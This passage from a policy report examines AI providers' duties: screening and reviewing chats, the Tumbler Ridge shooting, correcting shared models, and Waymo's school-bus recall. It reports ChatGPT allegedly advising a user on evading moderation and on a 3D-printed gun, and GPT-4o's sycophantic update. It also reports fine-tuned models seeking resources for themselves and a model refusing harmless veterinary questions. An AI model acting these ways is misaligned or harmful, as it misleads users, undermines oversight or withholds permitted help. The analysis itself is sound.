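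A legal duty to screen inputs is more doubtful. Requiring providers to screen everything users type would come close to what the ban prohibits, at least where the provider stores the material. The EU's Court of Justice has also objected to blanket filtering on fundamental-rights grounds, which would matter even if the ban did not apply. In 2011 and 2012 it ruled that courts could not order an internet provider and a social network to filter all their users' traffic for pirated works, partly because filtering would affect users' personal data and their freedom to receive information.

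### Objections to review

The false-alarm calculation gives a rough measure of the loss of privacy. With the first filter, strangers would read about 50,000 harmless conversations to find 99 dangerous ones, compared with about 1,000 with the second. A provider that wants to justify human review should therefore have to publish its false-alarm rate as well as its catch rate. It can also hide names from reviewers until they confirm a danger. Neither step helps someone who would not ask an embarrassing question if anyone might read it, so human reading needs a more serious danger to justify it than automatic blocking does.

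Companies similarly worry about trade secrets. A carmaker's requests may reveal an unreleased design, and the provider that reads them may also supply the carmaker's rivals or compete with the carmaker itself. Contracts can forbid the provider to use reviewed material for any other purpose, or a cloud company can review the material instead, as AWS now does for Fable 5. The Chinese standard requires providers to let users refuse training on their inputs, in no more than four clicks if the provider offers a settings option, but gives users no equivalent right to refuse screening.

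Some customers go further and insist that the provider store nothing. A classifier can still check and block an exchange without storing it, but human review and searches for patterns over several days need stored data. OpenAI makes customers with no-retention agreements responsible for their users' conduct, which is reasonable here if the customer can review the traffic. A small software firm without a safety team probably can't. An agreement between two companies also should not cancel whatever either of them owes to the people a user might hurt.

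Content review can also threaten free expression, because the same tools work equally well on any content that someone chooses to ban. The 31 risks in the Chinese standard include violence and threats to health, but also "harming the national image". A government that can order providers to filter violent content can also order them to filter content that it thinks harms the country's image. Companies may also restrict too much speech on their own initiative. Abbas and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by the Future of Free Speech, which argued that the content policies of leading AI companies often fall short of international standards on restricting speech.

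One reply is to limit the legal duty to a short list of serious dangers and leave out questions of truth. Recent court decisions offer some support. Abbas and colleagues report that the Bombay High Court struck down an official fact-checking unit in 2024 and that Mongolia's Constitutional Court struck down a crime of spreading false information in 2025. In their data, which run to the end of 2025, no court had struck down a law that regulates how platforms manage risk. They warn against generalising from so few cases. Another useful safeguard comes from the Chinese standard itself, whose reference methods include at least 500 test questions that a model should *not* refuse. Any duty to block could come with a similar test.

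The hardest objection to answer is still that the provider doesn't know the context. But in the calculation, the share of alarms that are true depends heavily on how common danger is in a given application, so a provider could partly address the objection by setting a different threshold for each application. It can do this knowing only that one customer runs a poisons unit and another a companion app, though it still won't know who is typing.

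### When review finds a threat

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She shot her mother and half-brother at home, then a teacher's aide and five pupils at the secondary school, according to CP24 (2026). She then killed herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, described the sequence in a letter to Canada's AI minister. In June 2025 an automated system detected the account. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. They banned her but did not contact the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". *The Wall Street Journal* reported that she had described scenarios involving gun violence and that staff had debated alerting the authorities. She later used a second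 account, which OpenAI's system for recognising returning banned users missed. The company found it only after her name became public.

The first stages of review worked: software flagged the account and people read it. The decision that followed is in dispute. Banning a user protects the provider's service, but it does little for anyone else if the user can register again, and it may also stop the provider from seeing what the person is planning.

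O'Leary writes that OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. A user no longer has to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental-health experts help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account. This suggests that a lower threshold was workable, though it doesn't prove that the original decision was careless, since we are judging it in hindsight. According to the letter, the work with experts on the criteria took place "several months ago", apparently before the shooting, but the letter doesn't mention reviewing accounts closed under the old criteria. According to Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, Canada's minister asked for such a review, covering every message the company had flagged in the past year.

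A lower threshold for referring users to the police also harms people. OpenAI has argued that too many referrals cause distress, for example when police turn up at someone's home, as Seek Your Sounds reports. False positives are a bigger problem here than in flagging dangerous exchanges, because reviewers have to predict what a person will do. Many people describe shootings to a chatbot for a novel or a game, or in anger. If one in 1,000 of the accounts that reviewers find alarming belongs to a future attacker, reporting all of them sends the police to 999 other people for each attacker. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), the law professor Michael Geist argues that companies should instead disclose more about their practices. Disclosure would let outsiders judge the threshold, but it can't settle what to do about an account that reviewers believe is dangerous. Canada's AI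 safety institute obtained access to OpenAI's protocols in April, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

#### The lawsuits

Survivors, victims' families and the province of British Columbia have sued OpenAI in California. The survivors who sued in September allege that the company made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the claims. In a filing made public on 7 December, it argues that it does not have the special duty to warn that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person, Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports.

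The comparison comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told a university therapist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, even if that means breaking confidentiality. OpenAI is right that its position differs. A therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge a threat, while OpenAI's reviewers had only text. There is also no public sign that Van Rootselaar named a victim in June 2025. But a therapist who breaks a confidence damages the treatment, whereas OpenAI had already ended its relationship with her.

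In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI staff had read the messages and discussed contacting the police. In a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, by contrast, the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The plaintiffs also say that ChatGPT helped her, a claim that does not depend on a duty to warn. *Mother Jones* reported that it advised her on avoiding OpenAI's moderation, and according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), it also advised her on making a 3D-printed gun. OpenAI replies that the plaintiffs quote selectively, and that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. If the plaintiffs are right, the case for a duty is much stronger, because OpenAI's own product assisted her. The number of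 refusals does not rebut this claim, since one useful reply about a weapon could outweigh all of them.

OpenAI wanted to keep the chat logs quoted in the lawsuits secret. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused, except for narrow redactions such as instructions for making weapons. Bot Mutiny reports that she found OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, applies to ChatGPT. Any provider that keeps conversations for review should assume that a court may make some of them public.

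#### A duty that depends on knowledge

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to tell the authorities promptly if it becomes aware of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. This rule could well apply to a chatbot provider that stores users' messages, because those messages resemble hosted material more than any other part of the chatbot's traffic does, but that remains untested.

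Because the duty under such a rule starts with awareness, a company can avoid it by not looking. If American courts hold OpenAI liable because its staff read the messages, other providers may decide to read less. To reduce this danger, lawmakers could require some review of the most serious risks, as China does, or protect companies that look in good faith and make a reasonable decision that turns out badly. The second option is easier to reconcile with the European ban, and it still leaves a company liable if it finds a clear threat and ignores it.

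ChatGPT is OpenAI's own application, so the company held the account and could have given the police any details it had about the account's owner. A provider whose model runs inside a hospital's medical-advice application may have only a scrambled user ID and a few alarming messages. In most cases, the provider should quickly alert the developer through a contact that someone monitors, because the developer or the hospital can identify the patient and knows what else the patient has told them. If nobody answers and the danger looks immediate, the provider should go to the police itself and tell them which hospital to call.

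## Updating a model that many applications share

Alerting a hospital may protect the patient who typed a worrying message, but it does not fix a fault in the model. A faulty model will keep giving other patients the same wrong answer until someone changes the model or the software around it. Changing a hosted model is technically easy, but hundreds of applications may depend on the behaviour the provider changes.

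### From a report to a correction

To address the pharmacy's report that the model reads pounds as kilograms, the provider first has to reproduce the error. It needs a full report from the developer, including settings such as how long the model reasons before it answers. It also needs to run the test repeatedly, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If the error appears in 5% of runs, the provider needs about 60 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

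The provider can then look for the cause by repeating the question with one change at a time: without the developer's instructions, without the retrieved passages, and on the previous version of the model. If the model still confuses the units with no instructions or passages, the fault is in the model. If the error disappears when the instructions are removed, they could be badly written, or the model could be misreading good ones. Neumann and Singh compare AI supply chains to a blended soup, in which it can be hard to tell which ingredient tastes off, and sometimes only the combination does. The provider and the developer therefore usually have to run these tests together.

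Once the provider has a candidate correction, it has to test it. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing every update on a permanent set of old cases and on a fresh set. The old cases show whether past faults have come back, and the fresh ones expose a correction that works only on familiar examples. The framework also includes a simple measure of how much an update changes behaviour:

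*D* = Pr[*g*<sub>old</sub>(*x*) ≠ *g*<sub>new</sub>(*x*)]

Here *x* is a request and *g* is the type of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the question to a person. The provider can use a high *D* to identify which requests to inspect, but not to determine whether the change is bad. *D* would not detect the dosing error, because one version recommends 300 milligrams and the other 660, and both count as answering. The provider therefore also has to check the doses.

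After release, the provider has to confirm that the correction works. It can run the original failures many times on the new version in an afternoon, whereas waiting for complaints to stop is slow. In the earlier example, 20 medical advisers together produced two dangerous doses a month. If the correction did nothing and staff report every case, there is still a 14% chance of a month without reports. If staff report only one case in ten, the provider has to wait 15 months before the chance of seeing no reports falls to 5%.

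### Choosing a remedy

The times below are rough estimates for a model that the provider hosts.

| Remedy | Time to take effect | Effect on the fault | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning to developers | Hours | None directly, but developers can switch off a feature or add their own check | Some developers miss or ignore it |
| Changed instruction or filter | Hours to days | Suppresses the fault in the cases it covers | Alters or blocks some harmless answers |
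| Return to the previous version | About a day | Removes a fault that the last update introduced | Brings back whatever the update had corrected |
| Fine-tuning | Days to weeks | Corrects answers to similar questions | Can change unrelated behaviour |
| New version | Months | Can remove the underlying cause | Changes many behaviours at once |
| Withdrawal | Hours | Ends the harm | Every application loses the model |

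A provider can combine these measures, for example by warning developers and adding a filter on the first day, then spending the next few weeks on fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can affect behavior far from its target, even though it looks like the most precise remedy. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. The harmful advice also made the models more likely to seek resources for themselves and to comply with harmful requests. Correct advice had a much smaller effect, which is reassuring for providers that train on correct medical advice.

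One of Kaplan's models could reason step by step before answering. When it did, the change did not show in its answers until 90% of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, it got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Customers often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a provider should test a fine-tuned correction with reasoning on and off.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

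OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that the company had to reverse to GPT-4o, then one of the main models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

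The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including the use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). Before launch, the new version did well in automated tests, and a small group of users liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and the company released the update anyway, which it later called "the wrong call". It promised to let behaviour problems block future launches and to announce even subtle updates.

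Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly went against OpenAI's published specification, which has a section on sycophancy. This criticism seems fair because, although no provider can test for everything, it can test for behaviour it has said in writing that its model should avoid.

The faulty version was in full use for only a few days, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It is unclear how much harm the version did. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) examines 185 reports of mental-health harm, with onset clustered between April and September 2025. The study mentions the update but adds that the growing use of chatbots may explain the pattern. The faulty version lasted less than a week, so it could hardly account for six months of cases on its own.

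OpenAI was able to act quickly partly because ChatGPT is its own application, so it saw users' reactions directly. A provider whose model runs inside a hospital's application might have waited weeks for the first complaint. OpenAI also had a good earlier version to restore. If a model has confused pounds with kilograms since its first release, restoring an older version doesn't fix the error.

### Why a fix can break other applications

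Developers adapt their applications to a model's behavior, including its errors. Suppose the developer of a veterinary program noticed the unit error long ago and added an instruction to divide every weight by 2.2. When the provider corrects the model, the correction protects the hospital's patients but causes the veterinary program to convert weights twice. The model converts a 44-pound dog's weight to 20 kilograms, then follows the old instruction and divides again. It calculates the dose for a nine-kilogram animal, so the dog gets about half the medicine it needs.

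Even a small risk to each application makes some damage likely when many applications share a model. If an update has an independent 3% chance of damaging each of 200 applications, the expected number damaged is six, and the chance that none is damaged is 0.97<sup>200</sup>, or about 0.2%. To have an even chance of damaging none, the provider would have to cut the risk to each application to about 0.35%. Trying the update on ten applications first offers limited protection, because there is a 74% chance that all ten will be fine.

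Many real applications use similar prompts and tools, so their failures are not independent. If the 200 applications formed ten groups of 20 that always broke together, the expected number of broken applications would still be six. The chance that none broke would rise to 74%, but if any broke, at least 20 would break at once. Testing the update on one application from each group would then be very informative. A provider can choose such a sample only if it knows roughly how its customers use the model.

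#### Evidence from recent updates

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, found that the same model update can improve results under one prompt and worsen them under another. They had language models judge how relevant a text was to a search query, kept the prompts fixed and compared the answers with human judgements. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, exact agreement with the humans fell from 55.8% to 35.6% under one prompt and rose from 39.0% to 45.1% under another. Updates that help overall can also introduce new errors. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did better than version 3.1 but misjudged 5.7% of the cases that the older version had judged correctly.

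Some changes between versions are much larger. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had 20 leading models review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. On 183 randomly chosen papers, the share rated worth accepting fell by 52 percentage points between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, which were released about seven months apart. Between two Gemini models, it fell by 53 points on 60 papers. Running the same version twice changed few verdicts, and telling the models that about 30% of papers are accepted did not close the gap.

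On a smaller sample, Opus 5.5 was closer than Opus 4.6 to human reviewers, who favoured acceptance in 31% of their reviews, compared with 82% for Opus 4.6 and 12% for Opus 5.5. The two versions ranked papers in a fairly similar order, with a correlation of 0.73, so an application that used only the ranking might have worked much as before. But if a medical-advice application refers patients to a doctor whenever the model rates their symptoms 3 or higher out of 4, a similar drop in ratings could stop most referrals as soon as the model is updated. Shifts this large are not inevitable, since the share of reviews favouring acceptance stayed between 0% and 29% in every generation of OpenAI's models.

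Software could handle updates better if it recognised the requests that a new model version is likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for a warning sign in small open models. They tested the model's confidence, several measures of disagreement between the old and new versions, and combinations of these, but none worked best across all tasks and updates. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. This produced a clear net gain in only one of the three examples they describe, because the old version also gets some requests wrong that the new one gets right.

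### Updates with a mathematical guarantee

Tests only sample what an update does. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, try to prove in advance that an update will preserve a chosen property. They treat the model's parameters as a point in a very large space and look for a region *T* around that point where every possible setting is good enough. In symbols, for every setting *θ*′ in *T*,

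E[*φ*(*θ*′, *x*, *y*)] ≤ *δ*

where *φ* scores the model's failures on a question *x* with the correct answer *y*, E is the average over all such questions, and *δ* is the highest average failure the provider will accept. To certify a region, the researchers give each parameter a range and calculate a limit on how badly any combination within those ranges could perform. The provider can then train the model on any data it likes. If the new parameters land outside the region, it moves them to the nearest point inside.

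The provider can measure failures only on a sample, so it needs a safety margin. For an error rate, the margin is √(ln(1/*β*) / 2*N*), where *N* is the number of test questions and *β* is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With 1,000 questions and a *β* of 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. To guarantee an error rate of at most 5%, the provider would have to show that every setting in the region has an error rate of at most 1.1% on the sample.

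The guarantee has several conditions. The old model must already meet the standard, so the provider cannot use the method to certify that an update removes the dosing error, though it could use it to protect other abilities while working on that error. The provider must also be able to score the property. The guarantee covers only the average score, so an update can stay within the limit and still turn some correct answers into wrong ones. For a shared model, the hardest condition to meet is that the test questions represent real use, because the provider doesn't know what all its customers' patients will ask.

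The method is also far from ready for a whole chatbot. The calculated limits get looser as networks get deeper, which can leave the early layers with almost no room to change. In the language-model experiments, the researchers kept the large model fixed and updated only a single layer on top of it, which classified hate speech or sentiment. If a model had to satisfy 200 applications, its parameters would need to stay inside 200 regions at once, and the overlap might be too small to contain the correction. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a more modest approach, which trains classifiers to make fewer new errors without guaranteeing that they make none.

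### Version pinning

Developers can avoid unwanted changes for a while by keeping an application on one fixed version of the model. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) suggests that before moving to a new version, developers write down what the application must always do, group their tests by type of risk, and reject any version that fails in any group, however good its average score. This works only if the provider keeps the old version running in the meantime.

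Applications that don't pin a model version can change without any action by their developers. Chishti and colleagues cite a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested a model name that OpenAI keeps pointed at the current ChatGPT-5. They used 14 opening prompts about subjects such as conspiracies and mania in October 2025, and compared the results with another team's from August. In August, harmful behaviour such as reinforcing a delusion was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour. By October the ratio had roughly reversed. Although the model had improved, any safety tests a developer had run in August were out of date.

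Even a pinned model version may change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment that used a dated version of GPT-4o as the evaluator. The main effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers checked the procedure and the version name and concluded that OpenAI must have changed the model silently. That is possible, but a fault elsewhere in the experiment could also have produced the eight zeros.

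There is better evidence that the systems around a model can change what users get. In August 2025, according to Chishti and colleagues, bugs at Anthropic misrouted up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and corrupted some of its text. A model's settings can also change its answers. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 began refusing to answer two veterinary dilemmas between rounds of testing, although its name had not changed. With reasoning off, it refused at least 471 of 480 such requests, but with a fixed allowance for reasoning it refused none. Developers should therefore pin the settings as well as the version, and keep running their tests even when the model supposedly hasn't changed.

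More seriously, pinning preserves known faults. If a developer pins a hospital's adviser to an old version for safety, the adviser will go on confusing pounds with kilograms after the provider has corrected the error in the new version. A provider could reduce this problem by releasing a narrow correction for the old version, much as software companies issue security patches for old releases. The developer would then have to test only one change instead of a whole new generation of the model. But the provider would have to test and maintain every version it supported, which gets expensive.

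### Retiring old versions

No provider can keep every version running forever, because each old version takes up computers that could serve newer ones. Guo notes that Anthropic released five versions of Opus between February and September 2026. When a provider retires a version, the customers still using it have to move whether or not the new one suits them.

*Prompt Migration* (2025) gives some idea of the work involved in changing models. Tursio had refined the prompts in its business search tool until they passed every test on GPT-4-32k. With the same prompts, 98% of the tests passed on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. A search company can probably fix the failures easily, but in a medical advice application, one of them might be a wrong maximum dose of paracetamol.

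The notice period should therefore be based on how long careful customers need to retest, and the provider should run both the old and new versions during that time so that developers can compare them. Makers of vehicles and medical devices may need longer, because a regulator may have to approve the change. The provider could reasonably charge for the extra months. Long notice makes less sense if the old version has a dangerous fault that the provider can't patch, since every extra month exposes more patients to it.

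### How quickly a provider should act

Existing rules give little guidance on speed. The European deadlines of 2 to 15 days are for reporting an incident, not for correcting the model, and China dropped a proposed three-month limit for retraining. A sensible standard would depend on the severity of the possible harm, perhaps along these lines:

| Possible harm | Example | Immediate protection | Lasting correction |
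|---|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | An adviser overdoses children | Warning within a day; filter, earlier version or withdrawal within three days | As soon as tests allow, with regular progress reports |
| Harm that a professional would usually prevent | A pharmacist's tool overlooks a minor drug interaction | Warning within a week | Within about two months |
| Inconvenience | Answers arrive in the wrong format | Entry in a public list of known faults | Next regular version |

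Three days is demanding but realistic for a hosted model. OpenAI took its first countermeasure about three days after it began releasing GPT-4o. Anthropic's correction of Fable 5 took almost three weeks, but the suspension protected users in the meantime. A small provider may need longer to find a lasting correction, but it can still send a warning or switch off a feature.

The provider's deadline should run from when it receives a credible report, not from when it finds the cause. Otherwise a provider that files reports away without reading them, as in the case of the child's overdose, would never miss the deadline. A single unconfirmed report may justify only an urgent investigation, and the provider can take stronger steps once it has reproduced the fault.

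The provider also has to weigh speed against the damage a rushed update could do. Two dangerous doses a month are a strong reason to release a correction, even if it might spoil the formatting in six other applications. But if the correction might cause one of those six to give wrong doses, the case for releasing it is weak, and the provider should block weight-based dosing for a few weeks while it finishes its tests.

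Whether the provider must correct the model, offer a correction or only warn should depend on who controls when the model is updated. The provider should always at least warn, because a warning takes little effort and doesn't disrupt the application. If an application automatically uses the latest version, the provider already decides when the model changes, so it should make the correction itself. If a developer has pinned a version, or a carmaker runs its own copy, the provider should offer the correction and let them install it after testing. A developer that receives a clear warning and does nothing should bear much of the responsibility for later injuries, although the provider may still be liable under European law for failing to supply an update.

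Faults that could kill someone should be an exception. Patients did not choose the pinned version and probably don't know it exists. If the developer doesn't respond within a few days, the provider should block the dangerous function on the old version without waiting for consent. The provider should block as little as possible, because if a hospital suddenly loses its whole adviser, patients may be relying on it that night.

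## Autonomous vehicles built on a foundation model

If a developer ignores a warning, the provider of a hosted model can block the dangerous function, but a provider whose model is built into a car usually can't, because the carmaker controls the software on the car's computer. A driving model has to run on that computer so that it works where there is no phone signal. The duties the provider could still have depend partly on what its model is used for.

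### Where the model sits

The most direct use of a foundation model is to drive, by planning a path that other software turns into steering and braking.

A model can also stay in the data centre and help engineers build the system that drives. NVIDIA suggests using Alpamayo 2 Super to teach a smaller model, grade that model's driving, or label video clips with the reasons for each manoeuvre. Other models generate scenes for a simulator, where engineers can test a car without endangering anyone. A fault in a teacher model may pass to the smaller model that drives the car. A fault in a grader is harder to trace because it affects which mistakes the engineers notice. For example, if a grader doesn't treat passing a stopped school bus as an error, a car that does so will get good marks.

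The third place is the voice assistant, which answers questions and may set the destination. It often runs on a hosted model, so its provider can review and update it much like a chatbot. But the assistant is not always fully separate from the driving system. The newer Alpamayo models accept plain-language navigation commands, and NVIDIA lists following passengers' instructions as a possible use. A carmaker that connects the assistant to the driving model has to decide how the car should respond when a passenger in a hurry says "go round that bus".

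Companies also differ in how much of the system they make. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving business, trains its own driving models, owns its robotaxis and has their driving logs. A carmaker that adapts Alpamayo has the logs and the cars but did not train the original model. Few such cars exist so far. NVIDIA says Lucid, JLR and Uber have shown interest in Alpamayo, but its head of autonomous vehicle research warns against treating the model's 600,000 downloads as evidence of production use. Most of the evidence from the road therefore comes from companies like Waymo, where it is clear which firm should act.

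### Checks on board

A driving system takes in sensor data and outputs a movement. Blocking a dangerous output means stopping the car from carrying out a bad plan, and there is very little time to do it. NVIDIA reports that an early Alpamayo model drove on city streets with a delay of 99 milliseconds, during which a car going 30 miles per hour travels about 1.3 metres. Sending each plan to the provider for approval would add to the delay, and the check would fail whenever the car lost its connection.

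The check therefore has to run in the car. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* describes a full NVIDIA driving system that combines Alpamayo with a safety evaluator and conventional driving software. A simple evaluator might check the planned path against the positions of nearby objects and reject it if it comes too close to any of them. It could also apply fixed rules, such as "stay still while a school bus has its stop arm out".

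Such a rule works only if the car recognises the bus. If the evaluator relies on the same model as the car to spot the stop arm, it will miss the arm whenever the car does, so a separately trained detector gives much better protection. False alarms also matter more than they do for a chatbot, where a needless refusal wastes a patient's time. A car that brakes for nothing may be hit from behind, and one that fails to move may block an ambulance.

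People can help only when the car can wait, for example after it has stopped. Otherwise, human review happens later, when the carmaker studies recordings. According to NVIDIA, Alpamayo 2 Super can help with this review by answering questions about driving footage, which lets a team search a huge collection for particular scenes. A carmaker could find every clip of a stopped school bus and look for cars that moved too soon. This is the equivalent of flagging, but the carmaker does it because it holds the recordings, and NVIDIA sees them only if the carmaker shares them.

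### Who must report, recall and update

Vehicle law mostly places its duties on the company that makes the vehicle or the driving system.

| Rules | Who has the duty | What the firm must do |
|---|---|---|
| US crash-reporting order | Manufacturers and operators that the regulator names | Report certain crashes |
| US recall law | The vehicle maker, and sometimes the maker of a part | Report safety defects, notify owners and provide a free remedy |
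| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The "authorised self-driving entity", which may be the carmaker or the software developer | Answer for how the vehicle drives and give regulators safety information |
| UN Regulation 156 on software updates | The vehicle manufacturer | Keep track of software versions, and seek approval for updates that affect approved features |
| UN rules on automated driving, 2026 | The manufacturer | Monitor vehicles in use, report safety problems and record driving data |

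The 2021 crash-reporting order from the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), covers automated driving and the more advanced kinds of driver assistance. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* proposes to extend the reporting with changes. Because the order concerns crashes, it leaves an important gap for software faults. If a car illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone, it has shown a dangerous fault, but there is no crash to report.

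Under American law, a vehicle defect can require a recall even if it hasn't caused a crash. The vehicle maker is responsible for defects in the parts it installs. If the same faulty part is in vehicles from more than one maker, federal regulations also require the company that made the part to file a report. This is the closest vehicle law comes to a duty on a shared supplier. In the United States, carmakers don't need approval before they update their software. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, while European authorities test and approve a vehicle before anyone can sell it.

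The government plans to bring the British Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. Until then, ordinary vehicle-safety law governs recalls, which manufacturers carry out under the supervision of the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency.

The UN's vehicle forum approved its first rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have audited safety management systems and keep monitoring performance after deployment. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* adds that the draft requires them to report "critical and significant occurrences", wording broad enough to include a near miss. The European Union already requires manufacturers to document that an automated system will be free of unreasonable risk throughout its life.

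The new rules come in two forms, neither automatically binding. One is a global technical regulation, and each country decides whether to write it into its own law. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't. The other, provisionally numbered 185, is a regulation for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives those countries six months to object. If no more than a fifth object, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 for those that accept it.

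### Waymo's school-bus recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In 2025 some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped as they should and then drove on too early. The company's own account, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), gives most of this sequence:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
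| 20 August 2025 | Waymo produced a software release that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do |
| Mid-September | The release reached most of the fleet |
| 22 September | In the first known incident, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then went on. Waymo found this through its own monitoring |
| 25 September | Police issued the first of 12 citations that Waymo links to the fault |
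| October | Engineers investigated a rise in such incidents, found the cause and wrote a correction |
| 17 October | NHTSA opened an investigation |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decided not to wait for the next regular release |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installed the correction on all 3,067 affected vehicles |
| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decided to conduct a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo filed the recall report |

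The problem was a side effect of an update. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses, and this feature had caused no such trouble before August. With the new prediction method, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the car drove on. The correction gave staying still priority over clearing the way. Waymo reported no collisions.

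By the time Waymo announced the recall, every car had the new software. Waymo didn't have to write to owners, because it owned all the cars. A carmaker that sells to the public would have had to find its customers and get the update onto their cars.

The correction reached the last car 56 days after the first known incident. Waymo might not have recognised a pattern in September, but it kept the cars on the road for weeks after the citations began. It could have gone back to the earlier software, losing whatever the August release had improved, or kept its cars away from schools at certain hours. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Austin's school district wanted the second option. Waymo later handled a different fault in stages. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that might slow down but not stop for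 a flooded lane on a fast road, all of which had an interim remedy by the time of the filing.

#### Whether the correction worked

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an incident in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. A Waymo car with no passengers stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

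The software in this case performed fairly well until a human reviewer gave it the wrong answer. It had stopped and sent the right question, but the reviewer told it to proceed. This incident could have happened even if Waymo had completely fixed the August fault.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the correction had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says most of the incidents the regulator had identified came after Waymo finished installing the correction. That is a bad sign, but it doesn't show that the cars became more dangerous, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before that, and much more time has passed since. A fair comparison would need the number of incidents per encounter with a school bus. Bot Mutiny's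 *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Citations are an imperfect measure too, since police don't see every offence.

Waymo announced two more recalls later that month (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the whole driverless fleet. Some had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo makes the model, runs the cars and studies the recordings, yet it still keeps finding faults that its testing missed.

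### One fault in two makes of car

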